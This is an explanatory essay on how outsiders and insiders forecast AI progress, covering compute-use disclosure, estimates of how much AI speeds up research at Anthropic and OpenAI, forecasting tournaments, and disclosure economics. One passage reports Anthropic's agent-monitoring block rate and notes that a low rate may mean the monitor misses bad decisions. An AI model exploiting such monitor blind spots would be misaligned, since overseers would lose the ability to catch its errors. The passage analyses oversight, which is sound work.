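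The company would then convert all the hours into a common unit such as H100 equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the work, and anything that makes models more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also improved safety. The company would separately estimate how much capacity was idle because of spare machines, breakdowns or racks not yet in use.

In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research takes 64 percent of compute and serving customers takes 19 percent. Another 2 percent serves customers but also produces data that the company trains on. Safeguards against misuse and other research take 4 percent each, and 7 percent is idle. The company would publish these shares with an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as not advancing capabilities. An outside auditor would verify the report.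 Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false statements carry real liability, such as financial disclosures.

Such reports would help forecasters most when a company changed its priorities. Dean and Larsen also give the example of a company that agrees to slow down and cuts capabilities work from 66 percent of its compute (counting the customer use that feeds training) to 20 percent. If the company's total compute quadrupled meanwhile, its capabilities compute would grow by only about 20 percent. Someone who could see only its chips and contracts would think capabilities compute had quadrupled too. But the reports would not have prevented the mistake about Claude, because they would give each activity's share of total compute, not the FLOP used to train each model.

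## How much AI speeds up research inside the companies

Even a full account of a company's computing power would not show how much research the company gets from it. That depends increasingly on AI, because frontier developers now use their models to write code, run experiments and find faults in training runs. If this research produces better AI, which then speeds up research further, progress compounds. Long-range forecasts therefore depend heavily on how large the speed-up is and how fast it is growing, which only the developers can measure directly.

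Two readings of one Anthropic staff survey imply that AI makes the company's progress roughly 1.2 or 1.75 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the speed-up stayed constant, five years' worth of unaided progress would take 4.2 years at 1.2 or 2.9 years at 1.75. If the extra 0.2 or 0.75 doubled after each year's worth of progress, the same progress would take 2.7 or 1.4 years. The doubling is hypothetical, but with or without it, an outsider who picks the wrong starting value will be wrong by about 15 months, six times the error from an internal lead of 2.5 months.

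### The Mythos survey

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from across its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic found this plausible but expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. It warned that many respondents might not have thought carefully about the comparison they were asked to make, and that METR's research shows software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

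METR had already criticized an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic cited in its February risk report. METR (2026) concluded that the survey results were little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the sample size, the coarseness of the question and how Anthropic had framed it. Much of the report's other evidence was also not public, including the internal test suites for AI research and the internal monitoring for signs of acceleration that METR mentions.

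The March question asked about projects that staff would have worked on anyway. If respondents noticed that condition, their answers should exclude most of the jobs that people take on with a capable AI but would never have done by hand, which are a common source of exaggeration. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on them, so counting them as four years of output would overstate the gain.

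When Anthropic first published the fourfold figure, in the system card for Mythos Preview, readers could not tell what it measured. Redwood Research published a reply that lists several possible meanings, including how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI and the share of the work that AI does, such as the share of the code it writes. The writer preferred "serial labor acceleration", which is how much faster everyone at the company would have to work without AI, including in meetings, to be as productive as they are with it. Having four times as many employees would help much less than making each of them four times as fast.

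He thought Mythos was very unlikely to be as useful as a fourfold speed-up of labor. He guessed that the figure was 1.55, and believed that well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought about the question would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he became convinced of a fourfold speed-up, he would cut his median forecast for the automation of coding from four years away to about 1.3, and his forecast for AI that matches human AI researchers from five years to 2.5. Most of the change would come from concluding that AI was already more capable than he had realized, and relatively little from expecting faster progress afterwards. Knowing the speed-up would therefore help even a forecaster who doubts that progress will compound.

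### From faster staff to faster progress

A fourfold speed-up of labor would not make AI progress four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. The Redwood writer estimates the effect on research into better methods with a simple formula. If L is the speed-up of labor and C is the growth in compute for experiments, then

speed-up of research = L^0.55 × C^0.45.

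With no extra compute, C is 1, and a fourfold speed-up of labor makes this research about 2.15 times as fast. He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to such research. The other third comes from using more compute in training runs, which faster staff do nothing to increase. So

speed-up of overall progress = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓.

A fourfold speed-up of labor therefore gives about 1.75, while his own guess of 1.55 gives about 1.2. The example of five years' progress starts from these two values.

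He is unsure of the exponents and considers a labor exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. If labor speeds up fourfold, that range gives an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 2.1. The two-thirds share may also be too low, since Kaplan later said that better methods have dominated recent progress. With a share of 80 percent, the central estimate rises to about 1.9. The formula also leaves out diminishing returns, so it describes the pace at one moment and can't show whether research will get harder as easy ideas run out.

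In Anthropic's own model, overall progress was much less sensitive to productivity. Anthropic estimated in the Mythos system card that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it saw, or about fortyfold. The Redwood formula requires a speed-up of only 5.3 times, and the AI Futures Project's model, as the Redwood writer understood it, requires about eight. Four months after the system card, Anthropic privately estimated that overall progress had sped up by just under two times. The productivity gain is unlikely to have grown almost tenfold in between. More likely, Anthropic's staff had the data and misjudged what it implied, or, as the Redwood writer suggested, the survey had mostly captured "vibes" that didn't correspond to any definite measure.

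*My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a set of estimates from just before Anthropic announced Mythos, follows much the same reasoning, so it adds detail more than independent support. It estimates that AI sped up engineering by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 at OpenAI and Anthropic by April, but sped up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. Engineering is just part of the labor that goes into research. The same engineers might say their current work would take three to 20 times as long without AI, because they have moved towards tasks that AI does well. The code is also sloppier than before, and often nobody fully understands it.

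Published figures for Anthropic therefore differ widely, depending on what they measure.

| Measure | What it compares | Figure for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | Lines merged per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 8 times |
| Self-reported output | Output with Mythos Preview against output with no AI | About 4 times (staff median, March) |
| Speed-up of labor | How much faster staff would have to work, without AI, to be as productive | About 1.55 times (outside guess, April) |
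| Speed-up of overall progress | Pace of progress with AI against the pace without it | 1.15 to 1.2 times (outside guess, April); just under 2 (Anthropic's private estimate, August) |

Anthropic concedes that its code figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR but was giving his own opinion, tried to estimate researchers' gain from that figure. One reader of his post considered a limiting case in which engineers had spent half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still needed the same amount of that other work. Even instantaneous coding would then only double the output of code. If the other work needed for each piece of code hasn't changed, output can rise eightfold only if that work originally took no more than an eighth of an engineer's time. Otherwise, AI must have sped up the other work too, or engineers must now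 be merging a lot of code that takes less thought. As an example of how more code can achieve little, a commenter on the post described a team that tests many more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

Anthropic has run into similar limits. Human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of it, and staff now have far more ideas and prototypes than the company can pursue. But some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at the other work too. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers took a wrong turn in an investigation, and had its models propose the next step. A separate Claude judge, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. For Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, the figure was 51 percent. In another 127 moments, when the researcher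 had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time.

### The companies' own measures

One measure that Anthropic began publishing in September 2026 grades research work by how much of it AI does, on a scale based on Epoch AI's. In work that "AI leads", people give high-level instructions and supervise while AI does most of the rest. Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to 杨 in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. More than 90 percent of the work reached at least "AI collaborates", a lower grade. Claude was not fully autonomous in any kind of work that Anthropic measured.

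That last result is hard to reconcile with the think tank IFP's summary of the July statement on automating AI research. IFP summarizes the statement as saying that frontier AI companies are close to fully automating the research, but the statement, which more than 1,300 employees of those companies backed, was more tentative.

The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months may exaggerate how suddenly the models improved. If many tasks were just short of the "AI leads" grade in February, a modest improvement could have raised them all to it. Forecasters also can't work out from the share how much faster the research goes. If the share refers to working time, AI-led work takes people no time, and everything else takes as long as before, staff would get through the same work about 1.35 times as fast. If supervising the AI took as long as doing the work, they would get through it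 no faster. A reader of the Redwood Research post had called this kind of measure relatively useless, because having AI changes what work a company does.

Anthropic counted more than a billion decisions by its agents in August, when about 30,000 were working at once. Its monitoring system blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. 杨 cautions that this rate does not measure how often the agents make errors or behave dangerously. A low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many bad decisions got through. The article also differs from EconoTimes on a 12 percent figure in Anthropic's July compute data. It takes the figure as the share of AI-driven research compute that went to safety, while EconoTimes takes it as the share of research compute that AI-driven work used.

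OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published earlier that month, reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. That is almost the same as running one agent day and night for each person at work. Until June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000.

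These figures measure how much OpenAI uses AI, and they can rise without research speeding up. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Experiments per active experimenter, which is closer to what a forecaster wants to know, also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown a lot too. High-level planning still made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

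OpenAI also said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September. It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

*My picture of the present in AI* guesses that AI sped up research much less at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI, because DeepMind's models in April were substantially worse at coding and at working as agents. But it adds that most DeepMind staff may have been using Anthropic's models under a compute deal, in which case the speed-up could have been much larger. So the quality of a company's own models is an unreliable guide to how fast its research is going.

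### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

METR had the best outside view of any company's speed-up when it assessed Anthropic in the autumn. Its team, which put in the hours of roughly 2.5 full-time employees, spent eleven weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

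The benchmark evidence is a little more precise. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks. News reports left out most of this. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and its opening line did not limit the claim to well-specified tasks.

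The pace of progress can also double for reasons other than AI. Anthropic had noticed its progress speeding up by the time it released the Mythos system card, but according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party summary of the card, it credited advances by human researchers. METR agreed that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025, but by October 2026 it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

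If so, Anthropic's progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). This assumes that AI's help before October 2025 was negligible. The result fits Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Under the Redwood formula, it corresponds to a labor speed-up of about 3.5. METR's lower figure of 1.3 would imply about 1.7, and its upper figure of 3 would imply about 6. The low end of that range is close to the Redwood writer's guess in April, and the high end is well above what Anthropic's staff had reported in March.

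METR reached this very wide range after seeing far more evidence than other outsiders could. It explains that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain. Full disclosure would therefore let outsiders debate the same evidence as insiders, but they still would not agree on a number.

### Whether companies will release their research models

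Outsiders can partly estimate the speed-up by using public models and guessing how much better the internal ones are. That becomes harder if companies stop releasing the models that are best at AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers about this in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four used to, and most of the rest were academics. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, ten expected companies to keep research-capable models internal and four expected public release. The other six gave mixed answers, such as that it would depend on the company. By the paper's broader count, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for their own use.

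The most common reason for expecting secrecy was that releasing a model would help competitors. Participants also thought that companies would gain more by using scarce computing power for their own research. One suggested that $100,000 of compute might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. As reasons to doubt secrecy, participants expected companies to need revenue to satisfy investors, and some expected governments to intervene. A startup founder thought people overrated the chance of secrecy, because holding a model back is expensive when a company has to raise another $20 billion every year.

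The researchers invited 182 people, but only about one in seven took part, and the sample was not random. They also used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The counts are too small and selective to use as probabilities, but the reasons participants gave have held up fairly well. By December 2026, Anthropic had released strong models such as Fable 5.2 but had no plans to release Model 2, which was unusually good at doing its researchers' work. Some participants had predicted this kind of compromise, with companies selling weaker versions and keeping the full capabilities for themselves.

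Field and colleagues also found that researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants attributed the difference to self-selection, pressure from investors, and insiders having seen progress firsthand.

The Redwood Research writer thinks that better measurements could settle part of this disagreement. He would shorten his timelines substantially if the speed-up proved larger than he expects, and he guesses that some people at Anthropic would lengthen theirs if it proved much smaller. He would like a third party to ask staff at several companies the same survey questions. He cares less about a representative sample than about finding employees who understand exactly what each measure means.

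## Whose forecasts have been more accurate

Outsiders can compare old predictions with what happened, even though they can't check most of what the companies measure. The fairest comparisons come from tournaments and panels in which many people answer the same questions and the organizers score the answers later. Several have compared superforecasters with experts, some of whom worked for frontier developers.

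### A tournament from before ChatGPT

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability each group assigned to four AI results.

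| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The four questions weren't independent, because anyone who expected language models to improve quickly would have done well on all of them. It's safer to count them as one large surprise, which the experts forecast less badly, than to multiply the four ratios together and favor the experts by about 65 to one.

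Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. On climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 320,000 tonnes and the median expert 600,000. Green hydrogen cost more than either group predicted, and the experts had predicted the lower cost. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology but were more accurate only on AI, so their better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general optimism among specialists about their own subject.

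With groups of 89 and 80, a real difference in accuracy smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations could also have gone unnoticed. Taking the median of many answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so combining forecasts mattered far more than who made them. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Those rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

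The tournament can't show whether inside access helped, because not all of its experts worked on AI, let alone at a frontier developer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes them as specialists in various fields relevant to existential risk.

### The expert panel

In June 2025 the same institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, policy specialists and technical staff at frontier companies. Arvind Narayanan, who had argued against deferring to insiders, is a co-author of the paper.

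Industry members answered much like the other experts, though few worked for the largest developers. Nearly everyone expected slower progress than the lab leaders, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The institute asked panelists to predict how the panel would describe progress at the end of 2030. The average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to choose "rapid", the scenario closest to the lab leaders' claims, and 28 percent to choose "slow".

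So far the panel, like the tournament, has underestimated AI progress. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the score at 94 percent by September 2026, so AI passed the experts' figure more than four years early. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, was more optimistic than most members, but he predicted 32 percent for the end of 2026 and AI reached 40 percent a year before that.

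The panel did no better on coding. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent within weeks of the survey closing. A reader pointed out that the model had solved five of 15 problems, so luck could have moved the score a lot.

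By spring 2026 the panel had raised its estimate of AI's impact. In its eighth survey, or wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, members again rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale. The statistician Nate Silver devised the scale, on which credit cards rate a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups.

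Even so, AI almost reached the level predicted in one of the new forecasts before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, a stricter test than the usual 50 percent. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. The institute noted that METR measured Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8. Measured in doublings, nearly nine tenths of the growth the median expert expected by December had occurred within 18 days.

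Inside access would have helped with that question, because Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos since February. But Anthropic had published many of the model's other results two weeks before the survey opened, so outsiders had clues too.

Superforecasters are no longer consistently the more cautious group. In the same wave, their median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour tasks 80 percent of the time was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. In the ninth wave, which closed on June 10, the median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage, compared with 62 percent for the median expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents those answers but does not yet report which group has been more accurate.

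That wave also shows how much a score can depend on a question's wording. Both groups gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the order didn't count because the models had already been released.

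### Outsiders who follow AI closely

Some outside forecasters have done much better than the panel's median. At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest began asking people to predict AI's progress in 2025, and 421 did. Most respondents with experience in AI had five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results.

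They predicted 40 percent on FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7, and were also very close on a set of machine-learning research problems. They overestimated AI on a test of software repairs, expecting 88 percent when it reached 80.9, and underestimated it by 20 points on a cybersecurity test and by nearly 13 on a test of ordinary computer use. Their errors went in both directions, unlike the expert panel's.

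The forecasters' worst miss was on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them a baseline of $4.7 billion, which used an old figure for OpenAI. But even tripling a better baseline of $6.4 billion, as the more optimistic forecasters might have done, gives only $19.2 billion.

People in this survey who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost unrelated to how dangerous people thought AI would be by 2100. We can therefore infer little from a good one-year record about who is right on the longer-term questions that divide insiders from outsiders.

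One of the most accurate forecasts so far came from outside the companies. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research within a few years. According to Todd, events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. But its revenue forecast was too low. It projected that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

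Outsiders who paid close attention could therefore match or beat the people most likely to advise a government. Todd says his own early forecasts were too slow because he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last and often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one. Staff at a frontier developer may have had better evidence on that point, but Todd corrected the mistake by the end of 2025 using public data.

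### Lab leaders' dated predictions

Public scorecards make the leaders of AI companies look poor at forecasting, but the predictions they grade may not be representative. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions and marked four as misses. Three of the misses came from Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk. The only hit came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an outsider, who had bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. AI Forecast Ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, also found that most forecasts for 2025 were too aggressive, but it notes that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to have high expectations of AI.

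Todd reached a very different conclusion in October 2026 after looking back over 18 months. He found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters slower still. The results conflict partly because scorecards select striking claims, while surveys also include people who expected nothing dramatic.

For a fairer sample of the leaders, the table includes every forecast in those two scorecards that came from a frontier developer or its chief executive and that public evidence had settled by early December 2026. It also includes OpenAI's goal of building a research intern, which neither scorecard lists. It excludes Mark Zuckerberg's guess that AI would soon write most of the code for Meta's own coding agents, because checking it would require Meta's internal figures.

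| Forecaster | Forecast | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk (xAI) | AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human | 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman (OpenAI) | AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change companies' output | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | AI will be writing 90 percent of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed |
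| OpenAI | AI will be capable of "very small discoveries" | 2025 | 2026 | Hit, but far too cautious |
| Altman (OpenAI) | OpenAI will have an automated AI research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Hit, by OpenAI's own measurements |

Five forecasts are too few to give a meaningful success rate, but the details are informative. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months. About seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged him wrong even if he had meant only code at his own company, Anthropic. Its best estimate was that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into shared projects, and 90 percent on a minority of teams. It expected the forecast to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it, which is two to three times as long as the middle of his range.

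Amodei did not clearly admit the miss. He told the software executive Marc Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when Benioff pressed him, he said it held "on many teams". The Redwood writer concluded that Amodei's casual remarks deserve little trust without a more precise official figure, but also thought that people often misquote him. In the same March interview, Amodei had said that within 12 months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code. A photo caption in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) dropped the "may".

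Altman's prediction about agents was hedged too, but his company encouraged people to take it seriously. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said that 2025 would be the year ChatGPT started doing things in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. A year later, Newport concluded in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that this hadn't happened. In OpenAI's own research organization, agents were working more hours than people by August 2026. So the prediction came true inside one AI company less than a year late, but that doesn't mean agents had changed the output of companies in general.

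OpenAI did better when it predicted its own research. MIT Sloan ME's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported the goal after an October 2025 livestream. In July 2026 Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*. OpenAI declared on September 6 that it had met the goal. But OpenAI both set the goal and measured the result, which Fortune flagged with the phrase "according to its own metrics". The forecast was also partly a plan, since OpenAI could direct people and computing power towards making it true, an advantage insiders have only when predicting their own company's work.

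Progress in mathematics surprised both insiders and outsiders. In 2025 OpenAI expected very small discoveries in 2026 and "more significant" ones in 2028 or later, but in September 2026 it announced that its model had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Todd wrote in October that the model seemed to have done so, though formal validation could take several years. Outsiders were much further off. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of that kind. Todd had given it a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, who had stopped running Google years earlier, was one of the few people to predict it, in a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

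Vague terms can make it impossible to say whether an insider was right. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. If succeeding half the time is enough, he was right by March, when METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. At an 80 percent success rate, even Mythos Preview reached only about three hours in May.

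Todd suggests correcting company leaders' forecasts by expecting what they predict for six months' time to take between six and 18 months. One engineer thinks AI will probably run most AI research by the end of 2027, about 13 months away. Todd's correction would move that date to somewhere between the end of 2027 and early 2030. But the correction is based on short-term predictions, and nobody knows whether it works for longer ones.

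A much bigger test of the leaders is Anthropic's forecast that in late 2026 or early 2027 AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The company also expected such systems to work through complex tasks for days or weeks. The mathematical results of 2026 support the forecast, but it also covers most other disciplines, and its outcome was still undecided in early December.

### Intelligence analysts with secret information

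The best-known comparison between outside forecasters and people with secret information comes from American intelligence. A US government research program paid teams to compete at forecasting world events over four years. The most accurate team was the Good Judgment Project, which each year named the top 2 percent of its participants "superforecasters." In November 2013, the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters did about 30 percent better than intelligence analysts who could read intercepted messages. Many people have since cited this as proof that talented amateurs beat experts with classified information.

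The study behind the claim made a different comparison, between a prediction market inside the intelligence community and an algorithm that combined forecasts from thousands of volunteers. Staff with security clearances traded in the market, and only a few dozen of the volunteers were superforecasters. The study covered 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, confirm that the algorithm was 34.7 percent more accurate. They acknowledge that they have no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst. Fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when Ignatius published his column, so his figure may have come from other data.

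The algorithm combined the volunteers' most recent forecasts, giving more weight to people with better records, more expertise and more promising psychological test results. Then it moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 100 percent. For example, a combined forecast of 80 percent means odds of four to one. Raising those odds to the power of 1.5 gives eight to one, or 89 percent. The adjustment makes sense because each volunteer has only part of the evidence, so an average of their answers tends to be too close to 50 percent.

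*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a small research consultancy's review of this study and others like it, found that the volunteers' result depended on how the researchers had combined the forecasts. Volunteers trading in their own prediction market did about as well as the analysts did in theirs, but a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. The researchers had also picked their winning algorithm after seeing the results, although several others came within 2 percent of it.

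The analysts may have had other handicaps. A market that only people with clearances can join has few traders, which makes its prices less reliable. One reader of the 2022 review, who had co-written a paper on forecasting in intelligence, suggested that the analysts might also have been answering questions outside their specialties, as when an expert on the Horn of Africa predicts the price of the ruble. The same reader cited experiments in which people gave information more weight because it was secret. If employees of AI companies do the same, they may trust an internal result more than a published one that is just as informative.

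Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared two sources of forecasts with the same access to secrets. They took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and put the same questions to the intelligence community's prediction market, which was more accurate. But the reports gave their forecasts in words, so the researchers had to ask five other analysts to estimate the probabilities the reports implied. Mandel (2019) objected that these estimates closely followed the analysts' own opinions. The study may therefore have measured how well those five analysts could forecast, rather than how accurate the reports were.

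These studies offer little evidence that outsiders forecast better than people with inside information, but they also don't show that inside information gives much of an advantage. The review by technicalities and colleagues found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters were about 3 percent better. The review also suggested, with 40 percent confidence, that expertise might matter more in a complex field like machine learning.

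The comparison between intelligence analysts and AI companies is also imperfect, because an analyst who reads a foreign minister's messages still has to guess what the minister will do, while an engineer who has watched a model finish a task knows that it can. The comparison works better for forecasts several years ahead, when the engineer also has to interpret incomplete evidence.

### The missing comparison

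No study has asked insiders and outsiders the same questions about AI at the same time, recorded which unreleased models each insider had used, and compared the two groups' accuracy. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closest, because its industry members and superforecasters answer the same questions every month. But only 20 of its industry respondents worked for the largest companies. With 20 insiders and 100 superforecasters, researchers would probably miss any difference in accuracy smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations, which is almost four times the gap between groups in the 2022 tournament.

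A good test would also score short-range and long-range forecasts separately, since an insider's advantage may fade after a few months. Comparing the same employees' forecasts before and after they first used a new model would separate the effect of access from the effects of skill and optimism.

Companies may be reluctant to let staff take part in forecasting, because an honest forecast can reveal confidential information. If ten Anthropic engineers all became certain in the same week that AI would pass some test by March, anyone who saw their answers could guess that the company had internal evidence for it. The organizers could keep the answers sealed until each question resolved, but then nobody could use the forecasts in the meantime.

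## What developers must disclose, and whether they should disclose more

A company that won't let its staff publish forecasts could still publish the facts behind them. Frontier developers disclose more than they did a year or two ago, but they mostly choose what to release and when. OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss figures while both were discussing ways to slow AI development. Pachocki had suggested that labs adopt "common limits" based partly on loss, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan described his own figures, released 12 days later, as "responding in kind". Nobody could have seriously debated such limits without the numbers. The companies have no similar reason to announce when they will finish pretraining their next models.

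### How to interpret silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that companies might reveal everything without a law forcing them to. Suppose every company has a safety score between 0 and 60, with all scores equally likely, and can prove its score at no cost. It may stay silent but can't lie. If every company stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average, 30, so companies with higher scores would gain by publishing. Outsiders would then know that the silent companies score below 30 and would assume they average 15. Companies above 15 would publish next, and so on, until only a company with a score of zero had no reason to publish. Outsiders could therefore assume that any silent company scored zero.

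This reasoning fails if outsiders don't know whether a company has anything to reveal, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose a quarter of the companies have never run the safety test but can't prove that they haven't. Companies that score below 20 can then stay silent, and outsiders can't tell them from the untested ones. Half of the silent companies have no score and would average 30 if they took the test, while the other half average 10. Outsiders therefore expect a silent company to score 20, so a company that scores 12 does better by saying nothing.

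Robert Verrecchia had shown in 1983 that a cost of disclosure has a similar effect. If publishing its score costs a company the equivalent of 10 points, a company that scores 20 gains nothing by publishing, because it ends up with the equivalent of 10, which is what outsiders would assume about a silent company anyway. Companies that score below 20 stay silent, even though outsiders know they all have scores.

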